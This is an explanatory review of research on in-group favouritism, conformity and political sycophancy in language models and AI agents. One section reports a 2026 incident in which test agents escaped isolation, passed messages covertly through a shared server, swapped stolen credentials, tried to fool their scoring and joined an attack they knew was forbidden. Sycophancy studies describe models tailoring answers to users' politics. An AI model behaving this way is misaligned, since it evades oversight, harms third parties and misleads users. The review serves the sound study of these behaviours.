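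A language model judge avoids some of these problems because it can consider a sentence's meaning. But GPT-4.1 gave the maximum score of 100 to a conservative persona's "We are committed to protecting the Constitution and the values it enshrines", and the same score to a liberal persona's sentence in favour of scientific progress. Neither sentence mentions another group. Prama and colleagues illustrate a score of 100 with people who call themselves the pure and rightful rulers of the land. The judge seems to have marked political conviction as bias, which would inflate the rise in scores when models are given personas. The average hostility scores of 45 to 64 without a persona are also hard to reconcile with the words most closely associated with "they" in the same condition, which include "lovely" and "gorgeous".

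Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) compared pronoun scores with two standard tests of stereotyping in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, a paper mainly about the circuits inside models that produce these completions. The out-group scores ranked four models in the same order as the stereotype tests. The in-group scores ranked them in the opposite order, so the models with the warmest words for "us" stereotyped least. Prama and colleagues conclude that warmth towards the in-group is a separate dimension of bias, which fits what Brewer found in people. With only four models, however, a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in 24. The reversal could equally mean that the in-group score does not measure bias, since measures of bias should roughly agree.

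The pronoun test is most trustworthy when it compares a model with itself before and after a change in training, using the same prompt and classifier. Most of the objections then apply equally to both results, and a jump from 83 to 550 per cent is far too large to be explained by completions about tomatoes. The test is least trustworthy for ranking different models or predicting how a model will treat people. Finishing a sentence about "them" doesn't require a model to make a decision like the one in Tajfel's experiment, where boys had to decide who got the money.

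## How AI agents come to favour their own group

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools and a record of what has happened so far. Developers now run teams of agents that pass work and information to one another, so an agent may have to decide which others to help. Several researchers have given agents arbitrary group labels, as Tajfel did with schoolboys, and watched how the agents treated one another.

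### Five hundred turns with a visible label

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, built societies of twenty agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the program picked an agent and a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions: compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Because partners were random, an agent could show favour only in how it treated them. Fixed rules then converted each action into a change in trust, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5 for everyone. Cooperation added 0.20, a compliment added 0.15, a neutral response changed nothing, and criticism subtracted 0.15. The agents saw their own trust scores before each choice. The simulations used six open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with twenty runs of each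 model in each condition.

All six models treated their own group better when the prompts showed which group a partner belonged to. By the end, the gap in trust between insiders and outsiders ranged from 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3), and it was still widening at turn 500. When the prompts hid the partner's group, the gap was no more than 0.008. In a further test, group labels appeared only twice per turn instead of beside every name in the list of trust scores, and 34 to 80 per cent of the gap remained.

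Visible group labels did not make the agents gossip or criticise more, and in some models the overall mix of actions barely changed. Llama complimented others on about 85 per cent of turns with or without labels. When labels were visible, however, its rate was about 12 percentage points higher for its own group, which works out at roughly 91 per cent for insiders and 79 per cent for outsiders. An auditor who counted only the total number of compliments would miss this bias.

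Qwen3 complimented insiders 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often, while it gave outsiders neutral responses far more often. The differences in compliments and cooperation account for nearly all of its bias per turn, since 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 is about 0.054, the extra trust Lee measured in an average encounter with an insider.

This is closer to favouritism than to hostility, but outsiders are still worse off. In the Falcon simulations, visible labels lowered trust in outsiders without raising trust in insiders. Trust in insiders ended at 0.670, almost the same as trust in everyone when no labels were visible, while trust in outsiders ended at 0.624.

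Sherif's theory of competition predicts that scarcity makes in-group bias worse. To test this, Lee let agents cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their own turns. The bias did not rise significantly in any model, and in Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062. But the limit also gave agents fewer chances to favour anyone, so the result is weak evidence against Sherif.

A bigger difficulty is that the simulations fed the trust scores back into the prompts. An agent that has been slightly kinder to fellow Kappas sees higher scores beside their names, and if it is simply kinder to those it trusts, it will keep favouring them whatever their label. The label still has some influence, since the agents named a group in 7 to 30 per cent of the reasons they gave when labels were visible and in about 1 per cent or less when they were not. The simulations cannot separate the label's contribution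 to the final gap from that of the accumulated history.

### Separating the label from the history

Chen designed experiments to separate the two. A society usually has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each gift goes into the logs of the agents involved, with everyone's group marked. Each agent then makes a series of decisions about two candidates, with no memory of the earlier decisions in the series. The decisions come in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent can see its log or the candidates' groups. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, in about 4,400 societies.

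All the measures are differences. *Favouritism* is the number of points an agent gives the in-group candidate minus the number it gives the out-group candidate, so it can run from −10 to 10. Writing F for favouritism, the other two measures are:

- cue effect = F (labels, no log) − F (no labels, no log)
- history effect = F (labels and log) − F (labels, no log)

Suppose an agent is free to keep points. When it sees neither the labels nor the log, it gives each candidate 2 points and keeps 6, so its favouritism is 0. When it sees the labels, it gives 3.25 points to the insider and 1 to the outsider, so its favouritism is 2.25. When it also sees the log, it gives all 10 points to the insider, so its favouritism is 10. The cue effect is 2.25 − 0 = 2.25, and the history effect is 10 − 2.25 = 7.75. The gifts are invented, but the two effects are the values Chen measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

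### When giving has a cost

The task had two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt said that it would receive nothing either way. Tajfel's boys were in much the same position, and Chen says the same of the agents in every earlier minimal group study of language models. In the other version, the agent could also keep points for itself, so giving points away left it with fewer. The table shows both effects, in points out of ten, for eight of the eighteen models.

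| Model | Costless: cue effect | Costless: history effect | With cost: cue effect | With cost: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
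| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Terra's cue effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25 points when giving had a cost. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a cue effect above 3 points when giving was free, and adding a cost reduced it by about 2 to 7 points in each of them.

However, Terra's two effects add up to 10 in both versions. An agent that has both the labels and the history gives everything to its own side, whether or not giving costs it anything. The cost reduces favouritism only when the agent has just the candidates' labels. In the costless version, the label alone pushes favouritism almost to its maximum, which leaves little room for history to increase it.

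The wording of the prompt accounts for part of the favouritism agents show when they have nothing at stake. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling the agent it would receive nothing, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter, although the agent's options were the same. When the agent could keep points, the share fell to zero. Chen's explanation is that a choice between two labelled strangers, with nothing at stake, prompts a model to act out group loyalty. That seems plausible, since the boys in Tajfel's experiment favoured their own group much more mildly. Giving up points is only a nominal sacrifice, though, because an agent has nothing to spend them on.

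### What a shared history adds

Chen varied the number of rounds of history from none to twenty, and in most models the history effect grew with more rounds until it levelled off. In Terra it had nearly reached its limit after two rounds, at 7.4 points, while in GPT-4.1 it was still rising between ten and twenty. The favouritism also extended to newcomers about whom the agent knew only their groups. In GPT-4.1 mini, the history effect was 3.49 points for two such newcomers, compared with 3.77 for agents in the log.

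The sizes of these effects depend on the prompt's wording. A plain-prose version eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini and reduced it from 2.45 to 0.58 points in GPT-4o. In nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen limits the strong claim about history to those nine.

Even for them, the label can't be ruled out as a cause of favouritism. The experiment shuffles the group names for every society, so in the first round agents have hardly any reason other than the label to favour their own group. Most of the later experiments also used the costless task for the first ten rounds, and that is where labels have the largest effect. The label probably starts the favouritism, which the agents then see in their logs and repeat.

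### Bias that seems to outlast the label

Agents that have played together keep favouring their own group when the final decision hides the group labels. They can still see names, so this is not clear evidence of a lasting prejudice that no longer needs a label. For example, a Blue agent choosing between A3 and A6 can check its log, where A3 appears as Blue and A6 as Gold.

Chen therefore gave the two candidates new names without changing the log. With the labels still hidden, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and fell from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, the new names made no difference in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

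The agents had evidently been recognising individuals. However, the test could hardly have come out differently, because two candidates with new names and no labels look the same to the agent. The test also doesn't show whether an agent that recognises A3 favours it because it is a fellow Blue or because it has been generous. Chen credits Lee with the idea of a bias that persists when labels are hidden, but Lee's simulations found no bias when the labels were hidden throughout. Lee instead expected audits to miss the choice of recipient.

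### Copying what the group does

To find out what agents learn from a log, Chen wrote the logs instead of letting the agents produce them. In one script, each group favours itself. In another, everyone divides the points equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, both groups favour themselves, but the insider in the final decision has always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the outsider 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism in the final decision, with a cost to giving and with the labels hidden.

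| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

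All eighteen models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. A model that was only repeating Tajfel's results from its training text would have favoured its own group in every case. When an individual's record conflicted with their group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured a generous member of the other group, while the four smallest favoured a stingy member of their own. Visible labels moved some middling models back towards their own group. GPT-4.1's score, for example, went from −1.6 to 0.5.

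Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed attachment to their group and conform to what they have seen it do. But insiders have been generous to the agent itself in the first script and mean to it in the third, so the agent may instead be repaying them or expecting more of the same, much as in Yamagishi's account of people.

In two more scripts, agents saw either only their own past gifts or only everyone else's. Agents that saw only their own gifts had nobody to repay, yet most of the OpenAI models still favoured their own group by between 4.5 and 8.2 points. Repayment cannot explain that, and conformity to the group does not quite explain it either, because the agents were following their own habit. Astra, by contrast, favoured its own group by 0.23 points after seeing only its own gifts and by 4.96 after seeing only everyone else's, so repayment and conformity both remain possible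 explanations for its behaviour.

### Attack, betrayal and changing sides

Among people, a threat from outside tends to increase hostility towards outsiders. When Chen scripted five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agents' own group, favouritism did not change consistently across the models. It rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1.

Betrayal from within the group had a much clearer effect. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along, agents in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models gave far less to uninvolved members of the group. They mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group repaired more of the damage than an apology did. Fifteen rounds later, Terra's favouritism was 2.3 points if nobody had responded to the betrayal, 6.1 after an apology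 and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits the idea that agents respond to what the group as a whole does.

Some results look more like ordinary partiality. When Chen tested how models responded to someone caught cheating, several, including GPT-4.1 and o3, were more lenient towards members of their own group than towards members of the other, by 1 to 4.3 points.

Agents could also choose a group. In eight of the OpenAI models, no agent accepted an offer to move to another group at no cost, even when that group was richer. When the richest other group invited them, 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents moved, but at most 3 per cent of Terra agents did. After a move, agents' stated loyalties often did not match how they allocated points, so a questionnaire about loyalty would have been a poor guide to their allocations. Terra agents mostly said that they still preferred their old group, but when they divided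 points between two strangers, they favoured the one with the new group's label.

### The newest models and the missing cause

Three of the newest models tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely favoured one group over another when they played among themselves. Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Its agents did this from the first round, so their logs contained only equal splits and they had no favouritism to copy.

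The models began to behave differently from one another when Chen supplied a log in which each group favoured itself. Astra's favouritism rose to 5.61 points and Sonnet's to 5.74, about the level of the much older GPT-4.1 mini, while Opus's reached only 0.83. Opus mostly did not copy favouritism from its log, but it did give more to the other group when its own group had done so, and it repaid a generous outsider. The evidence is thinner for the Claude models than for the others, with eight societies for each test.

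Astra and Sonnet would pass a test in which agents play with copies of themselves, but they might still take sides if they joined a team that already did. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a more general reason to test whole populations. They simulated a hundred simple learning agents that exchanged opinions and learned whom to trust, and made some of them more receptive to messages from their own group. Whether trust followed group lines depended on both the strength of this bias and the share of agents that had it. Without strong enough bias, the population could still split into two camps unrelated to the group labels. The researchers built the bias in, so the simulation does not explain how a language model acquires it.

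Neither Chen nor Lee isolates the training step that causes favouritism. Lee suggests that models learn it from human writing, but tested no base models, because these could not reliably produce answers in the required format. Lee's six models also differed in design, size, pretraining text and later training all at once. Chen compared finished commercial models, which differ in just as many ways. Something in Opus's training seems to have made it less likely to copy favouritism, but it could be the choice of text, the example answers, the preference training or a combination. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same scripted logs on one model after each stage of its training.

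### AI systems as a group against humans

People worry most that if an agent favours insiders, it might come to see other AI systems as insiders and humans as outsiders.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others using thirteen-column matrices like Tajfel's. More for one recipient always meant less for the other, and the three types of matrix differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When the researchers presented both groups as AI agents, the agents' choices shifted significantly towards their own group in all three types. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the shift disappeared and choices settled near the middle.

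Solidarity among machines would produce the opposite of this, since the boundary between AI and humans should then matter most. Wang and colleagues think that models generally tend to favour insiders, but have separately learned a norm of fairness towards humans that restrains this tendency. The norm depends on the agent believing it is dealing with a human, and the bias could return when agents were unsure. They also showed that an attacker who corrupts this belief can bring the bias back, and they proposed defences.

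The agents gave up nothing when they made their choices, so Chen's results give reason to suspect that the bias between groups of agents would be smaller in a task where they had to give something up. The effect on the difference between human and AI recipients is less clear. Finding no significant bias towards humans in one experiment also does not show that the bias is zero.

Trust differs from generosity, and the evidence on it conflicts. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms on a range of tasks. The models rated the human experts as more trustworthy, as people tend to. But when the researchers showed them how a human and an algorithm had performed and asked them to bet on one, the models disproportionately chose the algorithm, even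 when it had clearly done worse. Choosing the worse performer may reflect a mistaken belief that algorithms are generally more accurate, rather than loyalty, but it is still an error because the models had seen how both performed.

Models may also favour AI-written text. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose consumer products, academic papers and films from descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models consistently tended to choose the options that a language model had described. This could put a seller or job applicant who writes without AI at a disadvantage.

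A model may prefer AI-written descriptions for their style rather than because an AI wrote them. Prose like its own may be clearer or more familiar to it, and some of the AI descriptions may have been better. The preference matters for training either way, because developers often use models as judges in preference training. Caticha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used as judges favoured their own output. Training on such a judge's preferences could make another model write more like the judge.

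### Group identity in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to be isolated. Many found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages, and used these messages to exchange stolen credentials and divide up work. The agents formed something like a group without anyone planning it or giving them group labels.

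OpenAI's August technical report on the incident repeatedly calls the agents a "collective", but it uses the word for their coordinated activity and does not claim that they had a shared group identity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives better evidence about how the agents saw themselves. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

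About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In their reasoning, agents often called the others "peers" or "the collective", and many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" after others had asked it to run such an experiment.

But helping the group was seldom the only reason for joining the attack. METR used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives for each. The system labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 21 as wanting to help peers or strengthen the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted a general way to fool the scoring system, so a discovery by any of them could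 help the rest. Some agents that made sacrifices also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose.

None of this meets the definition of in-group favouritism, because there was no comparable outsider whom the agents could have helped but didn't. The transcripts also contain little sign of hostility towards humans. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about escaping human notice. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But no agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and only a handful considered doing so. Several recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, one reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". This is closer to the conformity in Chen's experiments than to group loyalty against an enemy.

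OpenAI traces the communication to training. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that some of them generalised this to collaborating through any channel they could find. Its review found that agents had occasionally collaborated through other channels during training, even when they did not have the tool, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents that had learned that cooperating is useful could have behaved this way without any sense of belonging to a group.

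## When group identity outweighs evidence in a model's reasoning

Much of the work people give to agents, such as checking a program for bugs, has a right answer, unlike dividing points between two strangers. An agent checking another agent's work has to decide whether to believe that agent. If it more readily believes members of its own group, group loyalty leads to errors as well as unfairness. To test for this, researchers give models questions they can already answer and then have other speakers contradict them.

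### Seven peers and one wrong answer

The method comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time. In a 1990 version by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose to 58% when the people giving the wrong answer belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when they belonged to another.

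Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested conformity in 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, they repeated the question in a new conversation, below the scripted answers of seven "participants" who all chose the same wrong option. The model saw these answers only as a list of letters, each with a group label beside it. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave up its right answer for the majority's wrong one.

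Soffer and colleagues used three pairs of groups: Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models. Averaged over the three pairs, the models' conformity was 13.3% with unlabelled participants, 16.7% with an in-group majority and 7.6% with an out-group majority. Both effects run in the same direction as in people, but the in-group effect is much smaller. An in-group majority raised conformity by about a quarter in the models, compared with four-fifths in people. The out-group effect is closer to the human one. An out-group majority lowered conformity by two-fifths on average in the models, compared with three-quarters in people. When the only difference was between Blue and Green, the models' conformity fell by two-thirds, to 4.2%.

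That last result is the clearest sign of bias, because a colour is no evidence of who is good at science. The other labels might be relevant, since a model could have reasons to think that GPT models are more or less reliable than its own family, and acting on those reasons would not be favouritism.

Unlike the other out-groups, a human majority did not lower conformity by a statistically significant amount; it fell only to 11.8%. A majority of fellow AI assistants raised it to 17.4%, the largest in-group effect of the three. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models already treated unlabelled participants as human, so the label added no information.

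In this experiment, every labelled majority was wrong, so distrusting the out-group made the models more accurate. But the models had not checked anything, and the same distrust could make them reject a good correction.

### The effect of one correct ally

Asch found that conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when just one other person gave the right answer. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven unlabelled participants give the right answer, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed a little less, but five of the others conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until nearly half the participants or more gave the right one.

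With group labels, the ally's effect depended on which group the ally belonged to. The table shows conformity rates in per cent when models gave only an answer and when the prompt asked them to reason before answering.

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group, answer only | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Out-group, answer only | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| In-group, with reasoning | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
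| Out-group, with reasoning | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The models had already answered the questions correctly when alone. Adding an ally who gave the right answer made almost no difference when the ally was from the same group as the majority. But when an outsider gave the right answer against an in-group majority, the models chose the wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%.

One possible reason is that seven identical labels are easy to ignore, while a single different one draws attention to the boundary between the groups. This would also explain why an in-group ally lowered conformity to an out-group majority. Whatever the reason, when the majority were AI assistants and the lone correct participant was human, conformity was 20.0%, compared with 17.4% when no one dissented. Soffer and colleagues give the example of an agent that must decide whose comments to act on when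 a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have already approved. The objection could make the agent more confident in the AI reviewers' mistake.

Labels presented as evidence of reliability had a larger effect. Soffer and colleagues told some models that they were "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and that other participants either were or were not. Conformity rose to 23.5% when a majority with the same credential gave the wrong answer. It reached 35.8%, higher than in Asch's experiment, when a participant without the credential gave the right answer against that majority. The audit was only a claim in the prompt, which any attacker could write, so it did not justify the extra trust that an audited system reasonably gets.

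### What step-by-step reasoning removes

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. The average differences between in-group and out-group majorities also shrank and were no longer statistically significant, and the outsider's harmful effect disappeared. Small effects in both directions remained for Blue and Green, and an in-group ally still helped against an out-group majority.

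Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the bias, but this partly depends on the measure. The in-group effect fell from 3.5 to 1.3 percentage points but hardly changed as a proportion of the baseline. An in-group majority raised conformity by about a quarter without reasoning and by about a fifth with it. The bias against outsiders shrank by both measures. Reasoning clearly led to fewer mistakes, and so to fewer caused by group labels, but it is less clear that it made the models less sensitive to whose mistake they were copying.

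Reasoning also has drawbacks. Developers often limit it to save money, which returns models to the condition where the labels influence them most. Soffer and colleagues cite earlier research that found reasoning can make models less willing to accept a correct majority, and that written reasoning often leaves out the cues that changed the answer. A reader who looks for group bias in the explanations may therefore not find it.

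The 12 models have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and none is among today's strongest. On eight of the tasks, the two smallest conformed to an unlabelled majority about 28% of the time, and the four largest about 7%. Every model conformed most on the hardest tasks. A stronger model would probably not conform on these questions, but it may still do so on questions that are hard for it.

### Trusting a peer with a similar background

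In teams of agents, group membership is often less explicit than a label like "Group Blue". Developers give agents personas with a job and a background, and some personas resemble each other more than others. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether resemblance alone makes an agent more persuasive.

Each trial had three agents, a subject and two peers. The subject received a persona from a large public collection, and a model wrote six variations on it, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". One peer took its persona from the three most similar variations and the other from the three least similar. The subject first answered a question alone. The two peers then each stated an answer without giving any argument, and the subject answered again. In the main test, the peers gave different wrong answers, so the subject had no good reason to prefer one to the other.

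The result is a score called the Tribe Coefficient:

- Tribe Coefficient = share of trials in which the subject adopts the similar peer's wrong answer − share in which it adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

A score of zero means resemblance makes no difference. The subtraction is easier to follow in a simpler test, where the subject heard from only one peer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o gave the peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8% when it was dissimilar, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway. Compared with answering alone, GPT-4o's error rate rose by 20.1 points with the similar peer and 14.2 with the dissimilar one, so resemblance added about 6 points of error.

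With two peers present, the coefficient grew as the difference in their similarity to the subject widened. GPT-4o's coefficient on MMLU-Pro rose from 4.3 points when the peers were almost equally similar to the subject to 20.8 when one was nearly identical and the other unrelated. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B showed the same trend. Lei and colleagues also compared 57 academic fields and found that the bias was stronger where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). Similarly, Soffer's models conformed most on hard tasks.

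The most worrying results come from trials in which one peer was right. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers were as different as possible.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 gained about 25 points when the lookalike had the right answer, but nothing when the stranger had it. Qwen3-8B gained in both cases, though less from the stranger.

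Expertise could be an innocent explanation for the bias. In the paper's sample prompt, the subject is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar peer is an artist, and anyone might trust the data scientist more on a technical question. This effect should mostly cancel out over many random personas, because an artist's similar peer is another artist, but Lei and colleagues did not match the peers for expertise. They showed that the bias nearly vanishes when the prompt hides the peers' personas, but that was almost bound to happen because the subject then can't tell which peer resembles it.

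### Three prompts that reduce the bias

Lei and colleagues tried three remedies, all of them changes to the prompt:

- *Identity-blind instruction* tells the agent that it is playing a persona but that its judgement on facts must remain objective, and that it should not let similarity to a peer affect its view of the peer's accuracy.
- *Structured counterfactual reasoning* takes three steps. The agent lists reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and then decides.
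- *Heterogeneous perspective ensemble* has the agent imagine what a neutral Logician and a Skeptic would say about the two answers, and then decide as if chairing a meeting.

All three remedies reduced the Tribe Coefficient substantially. The identity-blind instruction worked best, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the imagined advisers. Lei and colleagues show the size of each reduction only in a chart. They tested the remedies on one model, GPT-4o, and one set of questions.

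A short instruction did better than two procedures that make the agent think at length, which is surprising given how much reasoning helped in Soffer's experiment. However, the longer procedures keep the peers' personas in view and ask the agent to take each answer seriously, including the wrong ones. The short instruction names the irrelevant cue and tells the agent to ignore it. This only works if the prompt writer knows about the bias, and an agent in a real team may face cues that nobody listed.

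A more dependable fix is to keep the cue out of the first judgement. Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers, and then combining them. This also keeps the agents' errors partly independent, which is the main benefit of asking several agents, since one that copies its group adds a vote without adding information. Neither method changes the model, so the bias can return as soon as someone writes a prompt that shows who said what.

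### Motivated reasoning with a political persona

In 2025, Saloni Dash and colleagues reported that models given personas show human-like motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. The personas, which included political affiliations and genders, affected how the models performed on reasoning tasks. Eunjung Cho and colleagues found something similar when they gave models an occupation and a goal and had them summarise legal material. If this is right, a persona can bias a model's reasoning in roughly the way Kahan thought party loyalty biases people's.

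Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested for the same effect without personas. They repeated four experiments on American political opinion with ten models. In one of the original experiments, researchers described an energy law and told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. Expecting to justify their affiliation pushed people towards their party's position. The models read the same texts and answered on the same scales.

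The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared the two using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings of the experimental conditions match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' average tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and few individual results were statistically significant. Many models also declined to give an opinion, so only three of the ten answered often enough to count in all four experiments.

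This is less of a contradiction than it seems. A model without a persona has no party affiliation to defend, so telling it that it will have to justify one should have little effect. Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas, and these did not reproduce the human results either. That result is harder to reconcile, but the test covered only one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and opinions about nanotubes hardly signal party membership. Personas may produce motivated reasoning only where the model has learned that a group cares about the answer.

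Pate and colleagues found that asking models for reasons did not make them resemble people, but they did not measure whether reasoning reduces partisanship. Soffer's results offer little guidance on this. The questions had right answers that the models had already found on their own, so reasoning could lead back to them. A question about an energy law has good arguments on both sides, and a model can reason its way to either position.

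### Answers that follow the user's politics

A model with no side of its own can also judge claims by whom they help if it adopts the user's side. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs sycophancy. Preference training is a known source of it, because the people who compare answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and instruction-tuned models were more sycophantic, including on political questions where the prompt stated the user's politics.

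Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how much a model's answers change when one sentence states the user's politics. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, and checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans. With no information about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", this fell to between 14 and 43%. The matching sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93%. On their main measure, the distance between the models' answers and each party's, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

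Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume that the user leans left. When they asked the models which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. If so, saying "I am a progressive" would add little information. This explanation is plausible, but the assumptions a model reports don't necessarily drive its answers. The models may also have treated the conservative sentence as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican, which would make some of the shift role-play instead of flattery.

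The two models that shifted furthest, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, were both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With only six models, this may be chance, but it suggests that the protection Soffer and colleagues found on factual questions does not extend to opinions, where a model can use its reasoning to work out what the user would like.

Most people don't tell a chatbot which party they support, but the model infers their politics from the opinions they mention. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) simulated this in 7,500 conversations with six recent systems. In the conversations about abortion, a scripted user spent seven turns revealing views, which ranged across conversations from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models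 scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing any view counted as a refusal.

The systems differed greatly:

- GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. They averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, compared with 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash took a position in only 24%, but its average ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 depending on the user.
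- Grok 4.3 took a position in 15%. Its average ran from about 0 for strongly conservative users to about 4 for strongly liberal ones.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- Gemma 4 refused in all 900 answers.

Mistral Small 3.2 also refused most of the time, and when it did answer, it leaned liberal with every kind of user. GPT-5.5 moved slightly further from its starting point for conservatives (2.0 points) than for liberals (1.6), although Timoneda describes it as accommodating liberals strongly and giving conservatives only a compromise.

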